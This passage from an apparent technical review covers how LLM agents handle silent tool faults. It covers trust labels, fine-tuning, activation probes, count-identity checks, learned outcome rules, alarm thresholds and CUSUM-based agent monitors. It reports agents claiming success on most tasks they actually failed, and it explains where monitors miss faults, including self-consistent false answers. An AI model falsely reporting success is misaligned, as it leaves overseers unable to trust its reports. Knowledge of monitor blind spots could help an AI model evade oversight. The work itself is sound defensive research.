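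The labels had little effect on how often agents adopted false answers. Adoption averaged 75.4% without labels, 72.4% when the results were labelled as coming from Wikipedia and 72.0% when they were labelled as coming from Reddit. Agents adopted 71.5% of the false answers marked 0.10 and 73.7% of those marked 0.95. The word "low" reduced adoption the most, to 70.3%. On matched questions, it lowered adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label, one of the few differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Yang and colleagues left out the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a significant average effect.

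One reason may be that the agent had nothing better to choose. Every result in a run carried the same label and the searches never returned the right answer, so an agent that distrusted a Reddit result could not turn to one from Reuters. Labels might work better on a page that mixes reliable and unreliable results, but they might also lead the agent to reject correct results labelled "low". Yang and colleagues labelled only false results and did not measure how often this would happen. A provider would also need an independent way to tell which results deserve the label.

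### Training

Unlike instructions, training changes the model itself and can alter how it responds to tools in general. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search questions in four ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate 194 successful runs with correct search results. The second, a "recovery" version of the first, added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used 327 pairs of responses, each pair responding to the same false result, and trained the models to prefer the response that resisted it. The fourth, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, had the models attempt questions with correct and false results and rewarded correct answers.

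Each cell below gives two changes in percentage points, first in accuracy when results are correct and then in how often the model adopts false results. A useful method would leave the first figure near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Supervised with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
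| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

None of the methods did this for all three models. DPO came closest, but its effect was clearly distinguishable from zero only for Qwen3-30B. Supervised training made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects. Qwen3-30B generated all the examples, so the other two models were learning to imitate a different model, which may explain some of the damage. Examples in which the tool is always right may also teach a model to repeat what the tool returns. In reinforcement learning, if a model doesn't know the answer and every search result is false, none of its attempts earns a reward and it has nothing to learn from. The training sets were small, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scale they tested.

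Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) had much greater success in *PALADIN*, which trained agents on tool-use runs with injected failures and examples of recovery. According to Kraishan, recovery rose from 23.75% without this training to 89.86% with it. But Kraishan describes the faults as execution errors, which usually produce a message. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to respond to failures they can see, but little evidence about whether they can learn to notice false values.

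In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) mixed silent faults with many other kinds of disturbance. They used reinforcement learning in simulated environments where users were ambiguous or changed their minds and tools returned errors or truncated, misleading or redundant output. The model attempted each task many times in parallel, with disturbances in at most half of the attempts. Training began without disturbances, and the researchers made them more frequent and severe only when the model succeeded almost as often with them as without.

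On a noisy set of retail customer-service tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 36.40% of the time after this training, compared with 31.80% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise. Its score on the ordinary version of the tasks also rose slightly, from 46.49% to 47.59%. The mixture of clean and noisy attempts was essential. On food-delivery tasks with noise, the full method scored 21.50% and training without noise 16.00%, but training with noise in every attempt scored only 13.25%. It also did worse on the tasks without noise. A model trained without properly working tools apparently learns less about the task itself. These scores combine difficult users with every kind of tool failure, so they don't show how much the model's handling of false values improved.

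*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines its faults more precisely. Six kinds are explicit, and three are silent: partial data, stale values and factual errors. During training, some tasks could be solved by retrying, some required another tool, and some were impossible. On 402 retail tasks not used in training, faults cut a small Qwen model's success rate from 64.3% to 20.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate under faults to 26.4% and left the rate without faults essentially unchanged at 64.5%.

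The untrained model did better still, at 36.9%, when the harness gave it a written summary of alternative tools, recovery rules and how often recovery had succeeded after each kind of error. Combining the summary with training gave 40.8%. Training helped relatively more with factual errors than with several of the explicit service errors, which suggests that it can improve the handling of some silent faults. Overall, though, training helped less than the summary, which the harness could supply without changing the model.

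### Signals inside the model

Some agents that adopt false results have already written the correct value in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues looked for similar evidence in activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations of three models just after the code executor's first output, before the model wrote anything further. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell corrupted outputs from correct ones. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept the output, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a decision to reject it.

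On problems not used in training, the probes achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen corrupted output higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe can therefore use the activations to distinguish the two kinds of output almost perfectly, yet the models still accept the corrupted output. This doesn't show that the models know they are being misled. The researchers trained the probe on outputs labelled true or false, so it may have found a pattern that the model doesn't use when choosing its answer. If the pattern does reflect doubt, the models are failing to act on doubt rather than failing to form it, and a harness could read the probe directly instead of waiting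 for the model to object. This requires access to the activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

The probe may also have learned to recognise the artificial fault. The sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three decimal places, but it can have five after the harness multiplies it by a factor such as 1.37. Unless the harness rounded its results, a probe could identify some corrupted outputs by their extra digits, without any information about whether the sum was right. A better explanation for the high scores might be that the models form rough estimates of the answers and detect the mismatch. Even then, the probe would be picking up unexpected arithmetic results, and the same signal might not appear when a search result names the wrong chancellor.

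Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing the same probe on false search results or on wrong numbers from programs with ordinary bugs. Yang and colleagues report probe scores only for arithmetic with this one type of corruption, so the scores are not evidence that the probes detect falsehood in general.

Yang and colleagues also tried to use the signal to steer the models, which means changing their activations while they write. For each model, they used 200 problems to calculate the average difference between its activations after corrupted outputs and after correct ones. They then added a multiple of that difference to the activations on 100 other problems. If the difference represented suspicion, adding it should have made the model more suspicious.

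Steering worked modestly for Qwen3-30B. At the lowest positive strength, adoption fell from 58% to 45%, accuracy with corrupted outputs rose from 23% to 29%, and accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. At the highest strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model got only 10% of problems right even when the tool worked. For GPT-OSS-20B, stronger steering lowered adoption mainly when it also left more runs without a usable answer.

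Gemma-4-31B's results were the least consistent with the idea that steering simply raises or lowers a model's suspicion. The lowest positive steering strength reduced its adoption of corrupted outputs only from 28% to 25%, while its accuracy with those outputs fell from 17% to 7%, because it mostly replaced the tool's wrong number with another wrong number. Steering it the opposite way, which should have made it more trusting, raised that accuracy to as much as 36%. Evidently, steering a model along a direction that separates corrupted outputs from correct ones almost perfectly can still make it less accurate.

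## Checking results against relations that must hold

Instructions, labels and training all rely on the model to judge results. A harness can instead test a result without knowing the right answer, because correct results must agree with each other, as the tank's gauge must agree with its flow meters. Control engineers worked out which such relations a set of readings supports and which faults each one can reveal. Much of their reasoning also applies to database counts.

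### Parity relations

*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into two stages: calculating residuals from the readings, and deciding whether those residuals indicate a fault. The first stage uses parity relations, which are weighted sums of readings that equal zero when everything works. Chow had already set out the theory in a doctoral thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980). Potter and Suman had compared readings taken at the same moment, and the theory extends their work to readings taken at different times.

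Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, give a short derivation for the simpler case, in which time plays no part. With a separate symbol added for faults, it starts from this equation:

y = Hx + f + e

Here y is the list of readings and x is the list of unknown true quantities. The matrix H, a table of fixed numbers, converts x into the readings that perfect sensors would give. The list f contains the error that a fault adds to each reading, so it is all zeros when there is no fault. The list e contains noise, the small random errors that even working sensors make.

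The engineer then looks for a matrix of weights, V, such that VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives the residual, r:

r = Vy = VHx + Vf + Ve = Vf + Ve

The true quantities drop out because VH is zero. The residual therefore depends only on faults and noise, and the engineer can calculate it without knowing x.

Suppose a tank's gauge shows 400 litres. Over the next hour, the inlet meter records 50 litres and the outlet meter records 30. The tank should now hold 420 litres, but the gauge shows 350.

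| Reading | Litres | Weight in V |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 400 | −1 |
| Inflow | 50 | −1 |
| Outflow | 30 | +1 |
| Level at the end | 350 | +1 |

The unknown quantities in x are the true starting volume, inflow and outflow. The first three readings measure them directly, so their rows in H are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The last reading should equal the starting volume plus the inflow minus the outflow, so its row is (1, 1, −1). Multiplying each row by its weight makes every column of H sum to zero. For example, the starting volume has weight −1 in the first reading and +1 in the last. Applying the weights to the readings gives −400 − 50 + 30 + 350 = −70, which is the gap between the gauge and the expected 420 litres.

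Four readings of three unknown quantities leave one independent relation, and each further reading of the same quantities adds another. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) points out that an engineer can also treat such a relation as a "synthetic measurement". Here, the other three readings together give a second measurement of the final level.

### Faults that leave the residual at zero

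A fault does not change the residual if Vf = 0. In the tank example, this happens when the gauge reads 20 litres too high at both the start and the end, because the two errors have opposite weights and cancel. It also happens when both flow meters read 10 litres too high.

If V contains every independent relation, the undetectable faults are exactly those for which f = Hd, where d is some change in the true quantities. The readings are then y = H(x + d) + e, which is what healthy sensors would show if the true quantities were x + d. For example, a gauge that always reads 20 litres too high produces the same readings as a working gauge on a tank that holds 20 litres more, so no calculation on those readings can tell the two apart.

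Some faults are detectable only briefly. Chow gives a relation between a vehicle's velocity and acceleration:

r(k) = v(k) − v(k−1) − T·a(k−1)

Here k numbers the readings, T is the time between them, v is the measured velocity and a is the measured acceleration. If the velocity sensor suddenly starts reading 5 metres per second too high, the residual is 5 at that step. At the next step both velocity readings contain the same error, so the residual returns to zero and stays there. Chow's remedy is to predict all later velocities from one early reading by adding up the accelerations. The velocity error then remains visible, but small errors in the accelerations accumulate in the prediction.

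Checking measurements against a relation that involves other quantities can expose a fault that comparing them only with each other misses. Ray and colleagues tested this on a working research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reactor had two measurements of the temperature difference between the coolant leaving the core and the coolant returning to it. The researchers calculated a third value from the reactor's power and coolant flow, using the conservation of energy. They then made both temperature measurements drift by the same amount. The two still agreed with each other, but they moved steadily away from the calculated value. The tests lasted several months with practically no false alarms. During that time one flow sensor really did fail, and the system detected it immediately, although the failure was large and abrupt and therefore not hard to detect.

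All of this assumes that the engineer knows H, but in practice H is only an approximation. Chow and colleagues therefore list several plausible models of the machine and search for the weights that keep the residual closest to zero under all of them. They then use the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to rank the relations from most to least reliable. They would still keep a less reliable relation if one particular failure had a very large effect on it.

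Chow's thesis gives a simpler version of the same advice, from work on aircraft sensors. Acceleration is by definition the rate at which velocity changes. The two are also related through the aerodynamic forces on the aircraft, but engineers know that relation only from experiments, and it can be rather inaccurate. A residual based on the definition is therefore more trustworthy. Similarly, some relations used in software checks follow from logic, while others are only patterns in past data.

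### The count identity

Filtered counts satisfy a relation of the first kind. Every record that meets one condition either meets a second condition or does not, so the counts of these two groups must add up to the count for the first condition alone. Suppose 120 records in the catalogue come from tumours, of which 30 have passed quality control and 90 have not. If the service ignores the quality-control condition, it returns 120 for both smaller counts, and their sum is 240 instead of 120.

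Dip and colleagues built this test into SilentGuard, a harness that makes the extra queries itself. They write the relation as follows:

N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′)

N is the count the service returns, F is the full list of conditions, C is one of them, and F′ is the list without C. This is a parity relation with weights 1, 1 and −1, and the unknown quantities are the true numbers of records. The table shows how several faults affect the example, assuming a catalogue of 400 records, of which 100 meet the second condition.

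| What the service does | Both conditions | First but not second | First alone | Sum of the first two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120, as required |
| Ignores the second condition | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 instead of 120 |
| Joins conditions with "or" instead of "and" | 190 | 330 | 120 | 520 instead of 120 |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 instead of 5 |
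| Adds one to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | 122 instead of 121 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | 60 instead of 120 |
| Doubles every count | 60 | 180 | 240 | 240, as required |

The last two rows are exceptions. A service that ignores "not" fails the test even though it correctly answers the original question with 30, while one that doubles every count passes with a wrong answer.

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the service ignores the first condition instead of the second. When the test splits the records by the second condition, the two results add up to the total for all records. The service also returns that total for the first condition alone, so the test passes. Only a test that splits the records by the first condition reveals the fault.

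Dip and colleagues measured this with the harness alone, without a model, on 36 counting tasks for each of six fault types. Testing only the last condition flagged 88.0% of the results returned under a fault, and testing every condition flagged 97.2%. In the remaining 2.8%, the ignored condition did not affect the count, so the result was still correct. Neither version flagged a correct result when the service was working. The full test adds an average of 5.2 queries to each filtered count. Stopping at the first failure catches as many faults and cuts the extra queries on faulty results to 2.3.

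The idea comes from software testing, where programmers often can't say what the right output is. In metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu described in 1998, a tester runs a program on related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of an angle can still check that a program returns the same value for that angle and for 180 degrees minus it. Rigger and Su applied a similar idea to database engines in 2020. Their method splits a query into parts whose results must add up to the result of the whole query. Dip and colleagues describe the count identity as a two-way form of this method.

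Li and colleagues trace their check to Segura and colleagues, who applied metamorphic testing to web APIs in 2018. Segura's team wrote its relations by hand, 20 for Spotify and 40 for YouTube, and reported violations to the services' owners as bugs. SilentGuard runs its check while the agent is working, on the query the agent has just sent. Developers testing a service before release can't anticipate every query, and an agent's operator usually can't fix someone else's service.

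### Other exact checks

Unlike the count identity, a value-swap check doesn't require the service to support "not". The harness repeats the query with a different value for one condition, and if the count stays the same, the service has probably ignored that condition. In tests on real services, this check caught 26 of 28 misnamed conditions. Dip and colleagues class it as exact, which is a slight overstatement, because two categories can happen to contain the same number of records. This is unlikely among hundreds of thousands of records but quite possible among ten.

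To check whether a service discards a value, Li and colleagues compare three calls: one without the condition, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. For each call, they record the number of results and the identities of the first five. If the altered value gives the same result as no condition, the service has discarded that value. The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result, which it did not for 42 of the 135 parameters they tried. It also needs a large set of results. In a separate test of 19 free-text parameters, the service seemed to discard 9, but Li and colleagues considered only 2 of the 9 conclusive, both with more than 246 million rows. The other seven had between 2 and 50 rows, too few for an unchanged result to show that the service had discarded the value.

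The check with the least overhead needs no extra queries. If a service publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can compare each request with the list and stop any that contains an unknown name. This would catch the misnamed condition in the catalogue before the service could ignore it. It can't catch a misspelled value under a correct name, or a condition that the agent writes inside a free-text search string, as several scientific databases require.

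When a service returns records instead of a count, the harness can check that each one meets the conditions, that none appears twice and that their number matches the reported total. These checks can reveal a record that doesn't belong. Checking records one by one can't reveal a missing record, because every record that arrived may be correct. Dip and colleagues also propose relations they did not test: successive pages of results should not overlap, sorted results should be in order, and a value the agent has just saved should appear when it reads the entry back.

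A review of the documentation for 13 public APIs found that an exact check was possible for 61 of 84 operations, including all 43 that search or list records. It was possible for only 5 of the 16 that look up a single record by its identifier, because the service often has nothing else to compare the record with. These 13 services are unusually well documented, so the share of operations that can be checked exactly is probably lower elsewhere.

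### Silent faults in real services

The same comparisons can measure how real services respond to mistakes. Dip and colleagues sent queries with plausible but wrong condition names to 15 public research APIs. Ten of them returned the unfiltered count with a success code for at least one wrong name. The table shows five of these APIs.

| Service | Count with the correct name | Count with a wrong name | Times too large |
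|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemistry) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene (genes) | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
| GBIF (species records) | 11,681 | 31,660 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

The size of the error depends more on the query than on the quality of the service. ChEMBL's count is 691 times too large because the ignored condition would have excluded nearly everything. The smaller errors may be more dangerous, since a reader who would question a count of 2.9 million has little reason to question 18,185.

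The researchers also tested two other mistakes. Three services silently ignored a condition whose value was mistyped, such as a malformed date. The count identity or the value-swap check flagged all 15 test queries with such errors, and neither raised a false alarm on the correctly typed versions. When asked for too many records per page, six of the 14 services they could test returned fewer without an error message. One of those six, ClinicalTrials.gov, had rejected both of the other mistakes, and counting it brings the number of services with at least one silent fault to 11.

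These figures describe what happens after mistakes that the researchers chose. Li and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by letting models write the requests. They gave twelve models ordinary tasks on a people-search service whose documentation describes one parameter as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The service accepts at least 18 department names, but the documentation lists only that one. In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a name that the service did not recognise, and the call failed silently. The models failed in 9 of 178 attempts on two parameters whose accepted values were listed in full. When Li and colleagues added the list of departments to the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed.

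For this kind of fault, a better description prevents the error, so no later check is needed. But the agent's operator often can't change the description. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that in 40.1% of them, the publisher had stated at least one rule only in prose.

The agents rarely worked around the problem. Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, 11 included a second attempt with another value, and none of those attempts found the records. One agent removed the department condition and received 42,619,384 unfiltered rows. A harness could have used that call in a comparison, but the agent went on to try another department name.

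### Rules learned from clean runs

For many tools, a developer can't write down an exact relation in advance, but a harness can learn what normal results look like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) collect results from runs without faults and search them for regularities, which they call outcome contracts. The approach derives from Daikon, a program that infers likely invariants in software from its executions. The table lists the kinds of contract, with invented examples.

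| Kind of rule | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Every flight has a price | The field appears in every clean result |
| Type | The price is a number | The type matches one seen in clean results |
| Echo | The result repeats the order number in the request | At least 2 calls, with a match in all of them |
| Positive value | The price is above zero | At least 3 numbers, all positive |
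| Allowed values | The order status is one of those seen before | At least 4 text values, with no more than 8 different ones |
| Linear relation | The total is the price plus a fixed fee | At least 4 results with 3 different values, all fitting one straight line |
| Date order | The start date is not after the end date | At least 2 results, in order in all of them |

The program rejects a rule if it finds a single counterexample in the clean runs. It also uses field names to decide where to look for rules. It looks for allowed values only in fields whose names suggest a category, and for date order only in three fixed pairs of fields. It produced 15,041 rules from 400 clean ToolMaze workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model. Panthi and Abdelfattah divided the workflows into five groups and tested each group with rules learned from the other four.

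On the harder ToolMaze workflows, rules learned from examples flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that used only the published format of the results flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results. Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends partly on how rare faults are.

A rule can be based on very few examples. If the clean runs contain four orders, all either pending or shipped, the first cancelled order will look like a fault. Dip and colleagues estimate that a rule that has held in n clean examples has a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing on the next correct result. That is about 17% after four examples and 1.85% after 52, the largest number of examples supporting any learned rule in their ToolMaze runs. The estimate is deliberately cautious, but it doesn't account for changes in what clean results look like after the tool changes.

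The 79.6% detection rate is also partly due to the choice of faults, because several of the rules describe obvious errors of the kind ToolMaze contains, such as negative prices. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this with eight new fault types based on a published classification of silent failures in a working agent system, written by someone who had not seen the kinds of rule. Detection fell to 46.1% in runs with one model and 45.3% with another. These rates are probably a better guide to performance on unanticipated faults, though the researchers had to repeat the experiment after finding that the first version had put some faults in the wrong place.

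The rules also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. Some of the flagged responses were marked as successful but contained error messages. Nobody checked every flagged response, so this figure is neither a fault rate nor a false-alarm rate.

Learned rules cannot replace an exact relation where one exists. When Dip and colleagues applied the same method to their catalogue, the rules flagged a result in 3.5% of runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of runs without a fault. The wrong count looks normal, and the count identity check catches it only because the check sends further queries.

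### Where the relations fail

Even an exact relation can't detect an error that is consistent with itself. Suppose a search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10". The opposite search then excludes both batches, and the two counts still add up to the total. As with the tank, the check can't detect the error because a correct service would return the same counts if both batches had the same name. When Dip and colleagues tested a "consistent lie", the full check flagged at most 2.8% of the answers. An attacker could falsify counts this way on purpose, but an ordinary programming choice, such as matching partial names, can have the same effect.

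Unrecognised values cause a similar problem, and the two API surveys classify it differently. When the people-search service finds nobody under "vice_president", Li and colleagues count this as a silent failure. Dip and colleagues treat an empty result for a misspelled value as correct, because the service did apply the condition it received. The count identity normally still holds, because no records match the value and all of them count as non-matches. Li and colleagues suggest rerunning the query without the condition, which shows whether the rest of the query has any matches. A published list of accepted values can also distinguish an unknown value from an empty category, which rerunning the query can't do.

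A broken identity shows that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not which one. After finishing their method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran 36 tasks with each. The check raised an alarm in 122 of the 216 tasks, but in 43 of those the count the agent had asked for was correct and the error was in one of the extra queries. The check also missed 53 wrong counts. Most of these came from a search that matched word stems instead of whole words, and the rest came from a fault that counted some records twice.

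Missing values can break the identity even when the service works correctly. Suppose that 10 of the 120 tumour records have a blank quality-control field. Many databases treat a blank as neither meeting a condition nor failing it, so the service might correctly return 30 and 80, which add up to 110 instead of 120. Rigger and Su's method avoids this with a third query for the blank records, but SilentGuard doesn't include one.

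If data change between queries, a count identity can flag a correct result as faulty, and a value-swap check can miss an ignored condition. Li and colleagues sent one query twice within a few calls and got 3,216,043 results, then 3,216,042. If a record disappears partway through a count identity check, the sum no longer matches. In a value-swap check, the same change makes it look as if the ignored condition had an effect. When Dip and colleagues gave agents the wrong date format for iNaturalist, four wrong answers passed because the live total had changed between the request and the check. A harness can allow for small differences, but it needs a threshold. The count identity seems dependable on stable data. It held for all 25 live queries on which the researchers tried it, though that is a small sample.

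An exact check can't reveal that the agent sent the wrong query, as with the search for certified pre-owned cars. Dip and colleagues re-examined 60 wrong answers that agents had given on real services with SilentGuard running. The count identity, which the harness had not used on those services, would have caught 8. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the user's conditions and sent a query with a single term. In the other 38 the agent had written a different query, for example with plain words instead of a named field, and the service had answered it consistently.

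Open-ended text offers the fewest relations to check. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test with new fault types, the learned rules flagged 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 that changed part of a plausible text. The false summary that describes the Transformer as using convolution has the right format and contains no totals to add up or dates to put in order. Comparing it with the original paper would expose the error, but a harness would need access to the paper and a way to compare the meaning of two texts.

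## Setting the alarm threshold

A harness needs a threshold above which it treats a residual as a fault, because most residuals are rarely exactly zero, even when every source works. The tank should hold 420 litres at the end of the hour, but small random errors in the gauge and two flow meters might produce a residual of 3 or 4 litres. Rounding has a similar effect, so Panthi and Abdelfattah require a linear rule to fit their clean examples to within 0.00000001, but count a new result as breaking the rule only if it is off by more than 0.00001. Live data can also change between two readings. On stable data, a count identity needs no such allowance, because any discrepancy is an error.

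### Misses and false alarms

A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high misses faults. Suppose random errors in the tank's residual follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 litres, and a fault adds 15 litres to the residual.

| Alarm when the residual exceeds | False alarms on correct readings | Misses of the 15-litre fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 litres | 31.7% | 2.3% |
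| 10 litres | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| 15 litres | 0.27% | 50.0% |
| 20 litres | 0.006% | 84.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the engineer needs a better residual, for example from more accurate meters.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off on an agent that operates desktop programs. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. Their monitor checks for signs of trouble such as long outputs, unusual changes on the screen and phrases like "not working". They set the threshold by starting high and lowering it as long as a statistical test on successful runs showed, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate was below a chosen limit.

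| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% |

This procedure needs no examples of failure, which is useful because operators often have few labelled ones. But it limits only false alarms, not missed failures, and even at the loosest setting the monitor missed about four failures in ten.

### Why most alarms can be false

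Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it scored well in a test, because faults may be much rarer in use than in the test. Dip and colleagues gave a language model the results of their count check's extra queries and had it judge whether each answer was suspect. The model flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. If 2% of 10,000 runs were faulty, it would flag about 165 of the 200 faulty runs and 1,362 of the 9,800 clean ones, so only about 11% of its 1,527 alarms would be correct.

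In general, if p is the share of cases that are faulty, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this formula to four detectors. The rates come from different tests, and some are per run while others are per return, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic and don't rank the methods.

| Detector | Faulty cases flagged | Correct cases flagged | Alarms that are right if 50% are faulty | If 2% are faulty |
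|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own remarks, in Kraishan's trials | 58.8% | 26.8% | 69% | 4% |
| Judge shown the count check's results | 82.4% | 13.9% | 86% | 11% |
| Rules based only on published formats | 55% | 18% | 75% | 6% |
| Rules learned from clean runs | 79.6% | 1.39% | 98% | 54% |

When faults are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are right far more than raising the detection rate does. If the judge caught every faulty run, that share would rise only from 11% to 13%. If it instead raised a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 55%. Exact checks are attractive mainly for this reason. The count identity raised no false alarms in its tests on a working service, and a detector that raises none is right whenever it fires, however rare faults are.

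Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did the same calculation for a monitor that measures how far a model's activations are from those in successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs failed. They recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first. Ranking works for finished runs, but it isn't enough for a harness, which has to decide what to do with a return before the agent reads it.

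### How false alarms build up over a task

Even a low false-alarm rate per return can lead to false alarms in a large share of tasks. If false alarms are independent, then at the learned rules' rate of 1.39% per return, the chance of at least one in a clean task with 20 calls is 1 − (1 − 0.0139)^20, or about 24%. To keep this chance at 5%, the rate per return would have to be about 0.26%.

False alarms are probably not independent. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah found false alarms in 14 of 114 clean runs (12%). When they applied their rules to recorded responses from 427 public tools, all the flags came from 54 of them. For a given average rate, this clustering leaves more tasks with no false alarms, but a task that relies on one of the affected tools may have several. Operators can measure false alarms for each tool separately and correct the few rules that cause most of them.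 Repeating the call is less useful, because Dip and colleagues found that false alarms from learned rules tend to recur on the second attempt.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single readings usually misses a small error, even one that lasts for hours. Suppose the tank's inlet meter starts reading 6 litres an hour too low. Each hour the gauge shows about 6 litres more than expected, which is well within a threshold of 15 litres, but the residual now leans in the same direction every time. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a method that adds up such evidence, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

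S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the residual at step t, measured in standard deviations, and S starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level. While everything works, z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k pulls the sum down. The sum can't fall below zero, which prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later fault. Engineers usually set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect quickly, and they keep a second sum for deviations in the other direction.

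The 6-litre error is 1.2 standard deviations. With k = 0.5, it adds 0.7 to the sum each hour, ignoring random errors:

0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2

With an alarm level of 4, the alarm goes off at step 6, though random errors would make it somewhat earlier or later. A test that flags only single readings more than three standard deviations from normal has a 3.6% chance of firing at each step, so about 80% of the time it would not fire in any of the six steps.

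*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares methods by the average number of readings each takes to raise an alarm. Its CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

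The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the three-sigma test and raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma test is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. A CUSUM needs repeated readings to add up, so it suits an agent that requests a greenhouse temperature every few minutes better than one that asks a catalogue for a single count.

### Monitoring how an agent behaves

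An agent's work follows no known equation, but a program can learn from healthy runs what usually happens next. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) works this way, describing each step of a run with three groups of numbers. The first summarises the step's text, which in later versions includes what the tools returned. The second measures the model's confidence in the words it wrote. The third covers the agent's actions, including the tool it called, the time taken, the length of the output and any error.

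A small neural network predicts the next step's numbers from those so far. The monitor computes the residual by subtracting the actual numbers from the prediction, dividing each difference by its usual size in healthy runs, and squaring it. It takes the largest result in each of the three groups, averages it over several networks, and feeds it into that group's CUSUM. It raises an alarm when any of the three sums passes the threshold. Separate sums matter because the confidence group has only four numbers, and averaging them with dozens of others would hide a change in them. Dubey sets the threshold so that about 5% of the healthy calibration runs would exceed it.

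Dubey's collection contains 2,823 recorded runs in 25 datasets, including 770 with live agents and real tools. Most of the failures are injected. The table shows detection rates across nine sets of real agent runs, some of which lack certain kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Lowest and highest detection rates |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17% to 100% |
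| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

An agent caught in a loop behaves unusually for many steps, so the deviations add up in a CUSUM. But an agent that receives the wrong document may read it and carry on as usual. Dubey later added measurements of the returned content itself, such as how closely it matches the query and whether it contains odd characters. This raised the detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. Dubey accepts that these measurements can't detect a well-formed wrong number without an outside reference, so the monitor offers little protection against the catalogue's wrong count.

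The CUSUM also needs time to detect a failure. On runs collected by other researchers, its AUROC was 0.745, meaning it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well. But with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, because 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. Kumar and colleagues, who also use a CUSUM, had the same difficulty. With the 10% limit on false alarms, their monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several programs, but none on media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and claimed success.

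### Thresholds that stop fitting

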